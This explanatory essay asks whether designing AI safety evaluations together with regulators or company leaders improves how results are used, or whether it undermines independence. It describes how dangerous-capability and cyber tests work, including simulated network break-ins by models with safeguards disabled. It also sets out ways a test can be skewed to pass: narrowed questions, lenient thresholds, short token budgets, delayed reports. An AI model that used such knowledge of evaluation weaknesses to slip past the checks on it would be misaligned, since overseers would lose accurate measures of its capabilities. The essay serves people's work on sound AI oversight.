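# Does co-producing AI evaluations with decision-makers improve how the results are used?

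## AI safety evaluations, the people who act on them, and what counts as use

AI safety evaluations test advanced AI models for abilities or weaknesses that could lead to serious harm. These models are the large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as assist a cyberattack. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around a model prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. The two can give different results for the same model. For example, a model may be able to write working attack code while its filters block nearly every request for it.

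Neither test makes anyone safer until somebody acts on the result by delaying a release, tightening a filter or warning the people who run networks. This does not reliably happen. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society, who said that evaluations did not always change what companies did or released. One remedy is to involve decision-makers in designing the test, so that it answers a question they have. But decision-makers often have a stake in the result, and they may find a test they helped design easier to use partly because it is less likely to produce results they don't want.

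### One test in seven stages

An evaluation passes through seven stages: question, threshold, method, test run, interpretation, report and decision. In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network without human help.

Settling the question takes more work than it seems to. No test can establish whether a model "is dangerous". A test can establish whether the model, starting from an outside connection and with ordinary hacking tools, reaches the company's file server. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance of a ten-member network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to start from their purpose, because it shapes every later choice down to scoring and reporting. France's institute for AI evaluation goes further. Its advice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and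 open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, is to establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.)

A threshold is a result, set in advance, that should trigger a stated action. Here the threshold might be three break-ins in ten attempts, and the company would then hold the model back until it has stronger safeguards. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* named such thresholds as a long-term goal, with evaluators defining beforehand which scores would meet them.

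For the method, the evaluator might choose a "capture the flag" task, which AISI uses extensively. Evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in the target system, and a computer can score the attempt by checking whether the model found it. The method also includes elicitation, which is how hard the evaluators try to bring out the model's best performance. A model might find the flag once in ten attempts with a plain instruction, and four times in ten after the evaluators have spent a week improving its prompts and tools. The two scores would fall on opposite sides of the threshold even though the model is the same.

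Chance affects the result of a test run. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 40% will score below a 30% bar about one time in six over ten attempts, but less than one time in fifty over a hundred. The number of attempts therefore affects how often a dangerous model passes, as well as what the test costs. AISI has responded to time pressure with preregistration, which means writing down the design, the scoring rules and the form of the expected results before it receives the model.

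Interpretation turns a score into a claim about the world. The network's guidance is thorough on earlier steps but leaves interpretation out of scope. Four break-ins in ten might mean little if the target had no real defences, or if a student with a search engine could do as well. Two recent AISI tests show how much the target matters. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is evidence of what the models can do, but little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

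The report then presents the findings and their limits to someone who can make the decision. The following sections use the term "finished report" for the result when evaluators do all of this alone and hand it over at the end.

### Who runs the tests, and who acts on them

Companies test their own models throughout development. In a keynote quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Government institutes do some of the outside testing. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Independent organisations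 such as METR, an American non-profit, do more of it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, lists reasons for companies to use outside testers: confirming safety claims, adding independence of method and supplementing in-house expertise.

A decision-maker here is a person or body able to act on a result: a regulator, a minister, an agency or a company's leadership. Regulators and company leaders are very different users, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing between them.

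A regulator uses results about someone else's model, so letting it help choose the question or the threshold gives the party under test no influence over the test. The regulator may still have interests of its own. A government courting AI investment might prefer reassuring answers, and one that has just announced a crackdown might prefer alarming ones. But unlike a company's leadership, a regulator does not lose a product launch when the model fails. The leadership is both the user of the result and the party being tested, so if it helps design the test, it influences its own evaluation. It also holds much of what a good test needs, including the model, the engineers who know it best and the power to fix faults quickly. Evidence that regulators can safely help design tests therefore does not carry over to companies, and a scandal over a company's influence is weak evidence against involving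 a regulator.

### What co-production means

Co-production means that decision-makers share in choices about an evaluation (its question, threshold, method or interpretation) before the results exist. It comes in degrees. The lightest is consultation, in which the evaluator asks the decision-maker what it needs to know and then decides alone. AISI built its recent series of cyber tests, including Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. In joint design, the two sides make some of the choices together. The regulator and evaluator in the invented example might agree that the target should resemble a hospital's network and that the threshold is three break-ins in ten. With joint interpretation, the two sides also agree before the run on what each possible score would mean, then read the data together against that agreement.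 In the most involved form, evaluators work inside the organisation, as in an embedded assessment, where an outside evaluator has employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents.

The scale measures how closely people work together, not who has the final say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a 2025 exercise in which government institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model. The paper separates authority over content (supplying tasks or data) from authority over the framework (deciding what counts as harm and how to score it). Similarly, a regulator may attend every design meeting without deciding anything,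 while an evaluator embedded in a company may work among its staff and still write the conclusions alone.

Clear reporting is different from co-production. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, argues that consistent and well-scoped reporting lets policymakers assess risks and compare systems. That is probably true, but an evaluator can report this way after making every choice alone. If a study finds that officials act more often on readable reports, that is evidence about readability, not co-production. Working with experts also doesn't count as co-production unless they make decisions based on the results. *PolicyPad* (2025), a study of how experts can help shape AI behaviour, mentions that AI developers have designed biological and chemical safety tests with virologists. The virologists contribute knowledge, but they do not decide whether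 the model is released.

### Four kinds of use

The terms for different kinds of "use" come from research on how governments use social science, especially the work of the scholar Carol Weiss. The most obvious kind is instrumental use, in which a result changes a particular decision. For instance, the company in the example postpones its launch after seeing that four in ten break-in attempts succeed.

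Weiss thought commissioned studies settled policy choices less often than researchers hoped. Weiss's 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions that must coincide for this to happen. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive while those people are still working on the problem, and not conflict with strong political interests. Co-production might improve the timing and make the findings fit the decision better, but it seems unlikely to remove the political interests. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, likewise criticise the idea of a lone official who starts with a question, then finds, weighs and applies the evidence.

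According to Weiss, conceptual use, in which a result changes how people understand a problem without settling a decision, is more common. Conaway, writing for educators, quotes Weiss's remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of model testing, is intended for this kind of use. Its stated purpose is to promote a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public.

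Symbolic use means citing a result to justify a decision already made. For example, a company might set its launch date, then quote a favourable outside test in the announcement. Weiss described government agencies similarly using research to deflect criticism. AI evaluations may be well suited to this kind of use. Abdu and Jacobs, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, argue that policymakers invoke evaluations as if they were standards, and so claim the authority that standards get from a process of consensus and deliberation.

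Process use occurs when people change what they think or do because they took part in an evaluation, whatever it found. The evaluation scholar Michael Patton added this kind of use in the 1990s, and the William T. Grant Foundation's *What are different ways research can be used?* now lists it alongside instrumental and conceptual use. For example, while agreeing with the evaluators on what would count as a break-in, the company's security team might discover that nobody reads the alerts from its monitoring system, and fix that before the test runs.

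Real cases do not fit these categories neatly. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the agency's message that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Issuing a warning is a decision, so this looks instrumental, but the NCSC was asking organisations to understand the risk differently. The earlier consultation's contribution is also unclear, because such a dramatic result might have drawn the same response from an agency that had never heard of the test.

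The kinds of use a study counts affect how it compares co-production with finished reports. Only decision-makers who took part in an evaluation can show process use, so a study that counts it favors co-production by definition. A study that counts citations will include symbolic use, where the evaluation changed nothing.

### When more use does harm

Acting on a biased result can do more harm than ignoring a sound one, so independence should be part of the goal, along with use. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. Weiss saw the same danger in conceptual use, which can spread wrong generalisations as easily as right ones.

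A little arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit. Let *u* be the probability that a decision-maker acts on a result and *a* the probability that the result is right. Acting on a right result brings a benefit *B*, acting on a wrong one does harm *H*, and ignoring a result leaves things as they were. The expected value of the evaluation is then

*u* × [*aB* − (1 − *a*)*H*]

and more use helps only when *a* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that decision-makers act on 30% of finished reports, which are right 95% of the time, and on 60% of co-produced evaluations, which are right 90% of the time. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, co-production wins comfortably, by 0.48*B* to 0.27*B*. If a wrong result does nine times as much harm, the finished report is still worth 0.15*B* and the co-produced evaluation is worth nothing. Real results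 are seldom simply right or wrong, and the direction of the error matters as well: a false alarm delays a product, while a false all-clear can release a dangerous one. A company's leadership has an obvious reason to prefer the second mistake.

### Four parts of independence

Evaluator independence is freedom from the interested party in money, access, method and publication. An evaluator can have some of these without the others.

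The most familiar influence on evaluators is money. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that a company hiring its own evaluator may want a harsh stress test, or may simply want results that appear to show compliance. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one company whose models they test.

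Access is harder to make independent of the company, because the company controls the model. AISI says good testing requires a version of the model without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the company's staff. An evaluator that will need the same cooperation for the next model has a reason to be careful about what it says about the current one. Adan and colleagues treat this implicit pressure as a threat to independence, even when nobody censors anything.

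Independence of method means that the evaluator decides the tasks, the effort put into elicitation, the number of attempts and the scoring. It also requires some secrecy, because a company that has seen the questions could train its model on them. AISI has asked companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. Independence of publication means that the evaluator is free to report unwelcome findings. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions.

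AISI is more independent in some respects than in others. It is publicly funded, so no AI company pays for its work, but in 2024 it relied on the companies' voluntary commitments for access to unreleased models. Co-production most directly affects independence of method, because decision-makers mainly share in choices about method, and it need not affect funding or publication. Conversely, a consultancy's finished report has very little independence, even if the consultancy designed the test alone, when the company being tested paid for the work and the contract lets it withhold the result.

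## The case for designing evaluations with decision-makers

An evaluation can be independent in its funding, access, methods and publication and still go unread. Supporters of co-production think such an evaluation has failed. Patton (2002) writes in the *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* that evaluations "should be judged by their utility and actual use".

In early 2025 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a similar complaint about AI safety. Some people had hoped that alarming test results would shock lawmakers into acting. Elmore replied that no scientific result would replace advocacy, because most people know too little about advanced AI to tell what response a result requires, and there are few legal precedents. Elmore argued that results would need to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Another commentator, Jim Babcock, objected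 that evaluations also help experts keep track of what models can do. That is true, but most of those experts cannot delay a release.

Elmore was arguing for campaigning, not for better-designed tests. Supporters of co-production can agree with Elmore about the problem but propose a different solution. Before anyone runs a test, they would work with the people who can act on the result to agree on what action a given result would warrant.

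### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that information influences action when its users find it salient, credible and legitimate, all at the same time. This influential theory of why officials use some research and ignore the rest comes from environmental policy. They studied water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), and published the theory in a journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

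Salience is relevance to a choice the user faces. It depends on timing and scale as well as subject. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come, not just how much will fall. A health ministry would probably find it more salient that a model broke into a network like its hospitals' than that the model set a record on hacking puzzles.

Credibility is whether the user believes the information meets scientific and technical standards. Few ministers can tell whether evaluators put enough effort into elicitation. Cash and colleagues observe that people in this position instead judge by who took part, whether "interests" or "science" seemed to determine the results, and whether the organisation has been right before. Government AI institutes are only a few years old, so they have short track records and depend more on the first two.

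Legitimacy means that the user thinks the process was fair and took account of the people it affects. A company whose model does badly may accept the result if the evaluators gave its rivals' models the same tools and number of attempts. A government that supplied test data but had no say over what counted as harm might doubt the evaluation's legitimacy.

A high score on two of the three does not make up for a low score on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, was meant for the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those countries had little interest in the questions its scientists asked, and largely ignored it.

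Cash and colleagues contrast this with southwest Nebraska, where farmers depend on a shrinking aquifer. From the 1970s, farmers and water managers told scientists which questions to answer and which rules to test on a computer model of the aquifer. They asked, for example, what would happen if pumping were capped or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey did the complex modelling and used peer review to protect its quality. In parts of Texas, water districts that were ready to restrict pumping in the late 1990s had no close links with such scientists and lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents.

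The comparison is suggestive, though the two places surely differed in other ways. The Nebraska farmers also had a stake in the answer, as an AI company would, because a pumping cap would have cost them money. They helped choose the questions and the options, but the scientists kept their own standards for the modelling. Nebraska is therefore better evidence for letting interested parties help choose the questions than for letting them help with the measurement. Cash and colleagues warn that involving decision-makers can raise salience and lower credibility, if it looks as though politics has biased the science.

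### Patton's intended users

Michael Patton developed utilization-focused evaluation as a practical method for getting evaluations used. It begins by naming the "primary intended users", the particular people who will act on the findings. In *Utilization Focused Evaluation*, Patton (2024) has these users decide the evaluation's purpose, criteria for success, methods and timetable. Patton and Horton (2009), in *Utilization-focused evaluation for agricultural innovation*, explain that identifying an audience or an agency is not enough because "People, not organizations, use evaluation information". For an AI test, the user might be the official who drafts security warnings or the executive who signs off a release.

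Evaluators do not involve decision-makers in design by default. When Patton's team followed up 20 evaluations of American federal health programmes in the 1970s, nobody they interviewed had thought carefully about how to use the findings before receiving them. Patton (2008), in *Intended Uses of Findings*, contrasts these with a study of education that Congress ordered later in the decade. Its leader, Paul Hill, consulted people in Congress heavily while planning the study, carrying it out and interpreting the results. He looked for findings on questions where the parties could still negotiate, and his team supplied wording for amendments. Many specific changes to federal education law followed. But Hill had also worked on the congressional staff and knew education policy well, so we cannot credit the changes to involvement alone.

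Patton also makes an argument from values that would hold even if involvement did not increase use. Patton says no evaluation can be free of values, so someone must decide whose values frame it. In an example from NAAIMES, a company testing an AI system that screens job applicants must decide whether missing a strong candidate is worse than letting through a weak one. Likewise, setting the threshold for a break-in test at three successes in ten instead of one in ten means accepting more risk to hospitals in return for earlier access to a model. Evaluators who set the threshold alone make that judgement without having been elected or appointed to make it.

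This is a good reason to give the choice to a regulator who answers to the public, but a much weaker reason to give it to a company's leaders, who answer to shareholders while other people bear much of the risk. It also applies more to the parts of a test that depend on values, such as how much danger to tolerate, than to factual questions such as how often the model broke in.

### From involvement to action

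Decision-makers may be more likely to act on an evaluation's results if they help design it. Their involvement could focus the evaluation on a question they need answered, get them the results in time, teach them the evaluation's limits, and make them feel bound by a standard they helped set.

A test can inform a decision only if someone with authority has yet to make that decision and tells the evaluators about it. The evaluators must then turn it into something they can measure. INESIA, a French institute, tells evaluators to start from the decision and the result that would change it. Its 2026 advice is for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or expertise. According to AISI's summary, once they know the decision, they should run light tests to find out whether there is a signal worth pursuing in depth.

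An example with invented numbers shows why evaluators may be unable to design a useful test alone. A regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a model can break into hospital networks, and will approve it only if that chance falls below 20%. The evaluators plan a short test that a harmless model would always pass, and that a dangerous one would also pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the regulator's estimate should fall only to 31%. The regulator will refuse approval whatever the result, so the test is no use for this decision. A longer test that misses only 10% of dangerous models could bring the estimate down to 13%. The evaluators can easily calculate how sensitive the test has to be, but only if the regulator tells them about the 20% threshold.

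Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, want to apply similar thinking to AI systems that help governments conduct foreign policy. They screened nearly 80,000 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for this purpose, seven of them through stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. In the wider literature they saw a "supply-side bias", in which researchers often start with a model and a kind of failure, then choose tasks that will expose it. Their demand-side alternative starts with officials' work and divides it into small tasks. Researchers would write a "task card" for each family of tasks. A card for spotting signs that a crisis is escalating would specify the scenario, the signals, how those signals might be distorted and the conditions under which the system is uncertain. Evaluators would then check, among other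 things, how often the system raised false alarms. An official would remain accountable at each point in the work.

The proposal is untested, and it concerns AI as a tool for officials, not as a danger to the public. The difference matters because a ministry choosing a tool has good reason to want a candid test of it, while a company about to launch its own model has less to gain from bad news. A rail operator evaluating software for screening job applicants also has good reason to want a candid test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how such an evaluation might work. Managers want to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates more work, so the evaluators define a measure of productivity. They also write down the upcoming decisions, such as whether to go on with a pilot.

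Starting from decision-makers' questions can also leave gaps. Officials tend to ask about dangers they have heard of, so a programme that tested only what they asked about could miss a new one. And no test could answer some urgent questions, such as whether a model will cause a disaster next year.

Delivering results in time for a decision depends on decision-makers disclosing their real deadlines, which for a company may include a confidential launch date. The *Evaluation utilisation planning checklist* (2026), which builds on Patton's work, includes identifying those deadlines as a planning step. A contributor to On Think Tanks' *Three lessons on evaluation* argues that limited evidence that reaches a key decision is often better than robust evidence that reaches none.

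That advice is risky for dangerous-capability evaluations. UK AISI reports that the tests needed to measure a model's full abilities are becoming longer and more expensive, while rapid releases leave less time to run them. A rushed evaluator may cut the budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In cyber tests with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and that they then solved some tasks no model had solved before. Because a smaller budget limits what a model can show in the test without making it less capable, rushed tests will tend to wrongly suggest that a model is safe. UK AISI found that the underestimate can be larger for newer models.

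An agency that has helped plan the test will know this and may be able to postpone its decision. A company with a launch date may prefer the short test. Even results that arrive on time can go out of date. Zvi pointed out in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that Anthropic's Mythos model had already improved substantially since the version AISI first tested.

Decision-makers can learn a test's limits from a well-written report, but the argument for involving them is that people grasp such limits better while making choices that depend on them. ISED gives the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not mean that it is better. In the version of Patton's method listed by the online guide BetterEvaluation, users learn about the controversies over a test's methods and then rehearse using the findings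 before anyone collects data. In the break-in test, the evaluators could show a regulator three mock results (no break-ins, four in ten and nine in ten) and ask what the regulator would do after each. If no break-ins on a small budget would not reassure the regulator, it is much better to find that out before the test.

The understanding that decision-makers gain from helping to design an evaluation stays with the people who took part. An official who knows every caveat may change jobs, or have only two sentences to brief a minister. Taking part might also make people more confident without making them better informed. Someone who spent months choosing what to evaluate could be slow to admit that the choice was wrong.

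The idea that people will feel bound by a standard they helped set is the most ambitious of the four and probably the most fragile, because they have to agree to the standard before they know the result and have the power to carry it out. BetterEvaluation's *Identify primary intended users* limits the term "primary intended users" to people who have the capacity to bring about change. Patton and Horton expect active involvement to give such people a sense of ownership. More practically, a company that doesn't like a result will often attack the method, and it is awkward to call a target unrealistic after approving it.

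Decision-makers can easily abandon a standard even if they feel ownership of it. An executive who agreed to hold a model back if three of ten break-in attempts succeeded may, when four succeed, find reasons why the test exaggerated the danger. If the agreement was private, nobody outside the company will know to object. Making the agreement harder to escape gives decision-makers more reason to bargain for a lenient standard.

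### RAND's design for policymakers

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, try to get some of these benefits without having policymakers help design the evaluations. Wei (2025) described their approach in a short talk, *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*. RAND's AI evaluation team, which works mainly on biological risks, first asks whether demonstrating a capability would lead policymakers to pay attention and act. The capability should relate to something policymakers already worry about and to something they can do, such as using export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Wei accepted that this may mean testing capabilities "that are not the most concerning in isolation".

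The team then chooses a method from what Wei called a ladder of evaluations. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by open-ended questions and then long-form tasks, in which a model has to complete many steps towards a complex goal. Human uplift studies, usually randomised trials, are at the top. They measure how much access to a model improves people's ability to do something. Tests higher on the ladder are more realistic but take more money, time and expertise.

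How demanding an evaluation should be depends partly on how its results will be used. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, a summary of a policy article in *Science*, gives three conditions for a proportionate test. The test must provide meaningful information about the risk, there must be no equally effective test that is less burdensome, and the information must be worth the cost. An evaluator can judge the first two largely alone, but the third is hard to judge without knowing what decision-makers will do with the information.

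Finally, the team presents the result to people who may spend only a minute on it. Wei said a number means little to them without a risk model, an account of how the capability could lead to real harm. RAND's evaluators therefore aim to connect the number to a risk model, then to a risk threshold and a policy that would reduce the danger. Wei wanted thresholds partly because each new AI model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so officials who compare each one with its predecessor could miss a large increase over several years.

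RAND's AI evaluation centres are financially independent from industry, which Wei said helps them keep their reputation with policymakers. They show that evaluators can serve a government's needs without taking money from the companies whose models they test. But the centres design evaluations for policymakers rather than with them, which is a weaker approach. In Wei's account, policymakers do not choose the question, the threshold or the method. The evaluators have to predict which results will influence policymakers, and no policymaker has promised to act on any particular result. Choosing which capabilities to test based on the attention they will attract may also lead evaluators to neglect a serious danger that no policy yet addresses.

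### One cyber test, delivered two ways

The break-in test shows how these differences could add up. Suppose a government agency must decide by 1 June whether to order hospitals to replace some old software early. A new model breaks into networks that run this software, and into small companies' networks, in about 40% of attempts. The table compares two versions of the test, using invented details.

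| Stage | Finished report | Jointly designed test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The evaluators ask whether the model can break into a small company's network. | The agency explains its decision, and the two sides ask whether the model can break into a hospital that runs the old software. |
| Threshold | The evaluators set none, because they think policy is the agency's job. | The two sides agree that a success rate of 30% or more in the test will trigger the order. |
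| Method | The evaluators choose a generous token budget and 100 attempts. | The agency describes a typical hospital's defences. To meet the date, the two sides keep the generous budget for each attempt but settle for 40 attempts. |
| Test run | The model succeeds 40 times, and the work ends in July. | The model succeeds 16 times, and the work ends in mid-May. |
| Interpretation | The evaluators conclude that the model threatens weakly defended networks. | The two sides note that the model has passed the bar, although its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. |
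| Report | The evaluators publish 60 pages. | The evaluators send a short paper, and the agency already knows its caveats. |
| Decision | The agency has already decided to wait, and cites the report in its next annual review. | The agency issues the order. |

The finished report has the better measurement because its 100 attempts place the model's true success rate between about 31% and 50%, entirely above the 30% bar, while the joint test's 40 attempts leave some doubt. The joint test is still more useful, mostly because it concerns hospitals and ends before June. The evaluators could have learned about both needs by calling the agency once, without making any decisions jointly.

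A phone call would not have provided the agreed threshold. Without it, officials who dreaded the cost of replacing the software could have pointed to the range of 26% to 55%, called the evidence inconclusive and waited for more. That excuse was harder to use because they had agreed that the success rate in the test would decide the matter.

The example also assumes that the agency wanted to know the answer. An agency that hoped to avoid the order could have described an unusually well-defended hospital as typical. The model might then have failed nearly every time, and evaluators who had never worked with a hospital's network would have been unlikely to notice why.

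## The case for keeping evaluators independent of decision-makers

The main reason to keep evaluators apart from the people who will use their results is that ordinary design choices can determine the outcome before the test begins, and nobody who reads only the score will notice. For example, an agency can spoil a test without falsifying anything by describing an unusually well-defended hospital as typical. Supporters of separation would let decision-makers supply information and act on the findings, but not choose the question, set the threshold or help interpret the data.

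The argument for independence applies even when everyone acts in good faith. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that financial ties and prior commitments can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even without conscious intent. They compare evaluators with forensic scientists, who needed safeguards against bias despite their expertise and good intentions. Supporters of separation can also accept that involving decision-makers makes them readier to act on results, because greater use does not help if the results are wrong.

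### How involvement weakens an evaluation

Decision-makers who help design an evaluation can avoid bad results by keeping some questions out of it. A company might welcome tests of whether its public model can help make a biological weapon but steer evaluators away from how its staff use a stronger, unreleased model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine this internal use, along with information security and how a company makes safety decisions. Kalkar and colleagues worry that companies already set the agenda for the whole field. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators who worked to that definition would have little reason to look for smaller, more common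 harms. Governments might also steer evaluators away from awkward questions, such as those about the AI systems their armies and benefits offices use. In either case, the evaluator loses independence of method, and outsiders are unlikely to find out because reports do not list the questions that evaluators left out.

Fixing a threshold in advance stops people from choosing it to suit the result, but only if they do not already know roughly what the result will be. A company usually does know, because it has tested the model itself. In a test of 100 attempts, a model that breaks into a network 40% of the time would almost always reach the 30% threshold from the hospital example, but it would reach a 50% threshold only about 3 times in 100. A company that has seen its own score of 40% can sincerely argue for 50% on the grounds that the network is artificial or the token budget generous. The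 evaluator will then preregister a threshold that the model was never likely to reach. This is also a loss of method, and companies are the greater threat because a government seldom knows the score beforehand, though it may know which result would oblige it to spend money.

After the test, people can still argue about how to word the result. An evaluator could truthfully write that a model broke in 40 times out of 100, or that it showed some ability against a simplified target. Joint interpretation gives an interested party a legitimate say in which sentence appears, so the evaluator loses some independence in what it publishes as well as in how it tests. A ministry that has just announced a partnership with a developer may want the milder sentence as much as the developer does. But evaluators do make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to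 correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a company that calls the test network unrealistic may be correcting an error or lobbying, and may not be sure which.

A party that cannot change a report may still be able to hold it back. Delay can work nearly as well as a veto. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading companies' model releases at about two months, so a report that comes out three months late may describe a model that most customers have stopped using. Companies can block publication through contracts and confidentiality claims, and governments through secrecy rules. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help an attacker, but independence depends on who decides what to withhold. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, withholds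 hazardous material by its own criteria and lets developers identify confidential business information before it publishes. It does not let them remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Fear of losing access can cause all this damage even if nobody gives the evaluator an instruction. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) tells a story about a brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. While he is assessing her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that anything less than a glowing report will cost him both the job and future evaluations, so he decides to write a favourable one. The evaluator in this story depends on the company for money as well as access. The threat comes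 mostly from companies, and it also affects government institutes that depend on voluntary access. An evaluator funded by government contracts has a similar reason not to embarrass a ministry.

Finally, outsiders may stop believing the results, even when the evaluation was sound and the evaluator stayed fully independent. Suppose a good test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. An outsider who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be about 90% confident that it is safe after it passes. But if the outsider sees a 30% chance that the company shaped the test so that any model would pass, the same result should raise their confidence to only 72%. This is true even if the company did nothing wrong, because the outsider has no way of knowing that. A failed test is still equally strong evidence of danger in this example, because a rigged test would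 have passed the model.

A government that helps design a company's test invites similar suspicion if it is also subsidising or suing that company. Too little suspicion from outsiders is also dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly constructed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

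### Rules for staying independent

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would also define their own measures and criteria, whereas in a co-produced evaluation they might check the company's preferred ones. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are partly proposing rules for their own profession and arguing for more of its work.

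The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a narrower standard in December 2025, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, founded the Forum and chairs it. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time for a thorough assessment, and autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. An evaluator would struggle to meet the autonomy condition if the company had helped to choose the test's method.

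Kalkar and colleagues report that AEF-1 bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold its shares. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, is an example of how an evaluator can apply the rest of it. It refuses funding that depends on the results, gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work, and discloses other potential conflicts of interest. It does ask some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it discloses this in its public reports.

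Bak-Coleman thinks the AEF-1 standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about family and friends. It does cover shares held by immediate family, so this dispute is about how far the rule should reach. The most serious objection is that declaring interests cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more where evaluators work inside companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the company. It also calls on companies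 to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder for one nervous evaluator to bury a finding.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and take the choice of evaluator away from the company. They write about independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They fear a repeat of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could ask another. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is a fair description of the commercial market, but "entirely" is too strong because government institutes also test models.

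In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the law would make companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. They also could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures, since either incentive would bias them. Illinois has adopted part of the idea in a law that, from 2028, will require large developers to undergo annual audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them.

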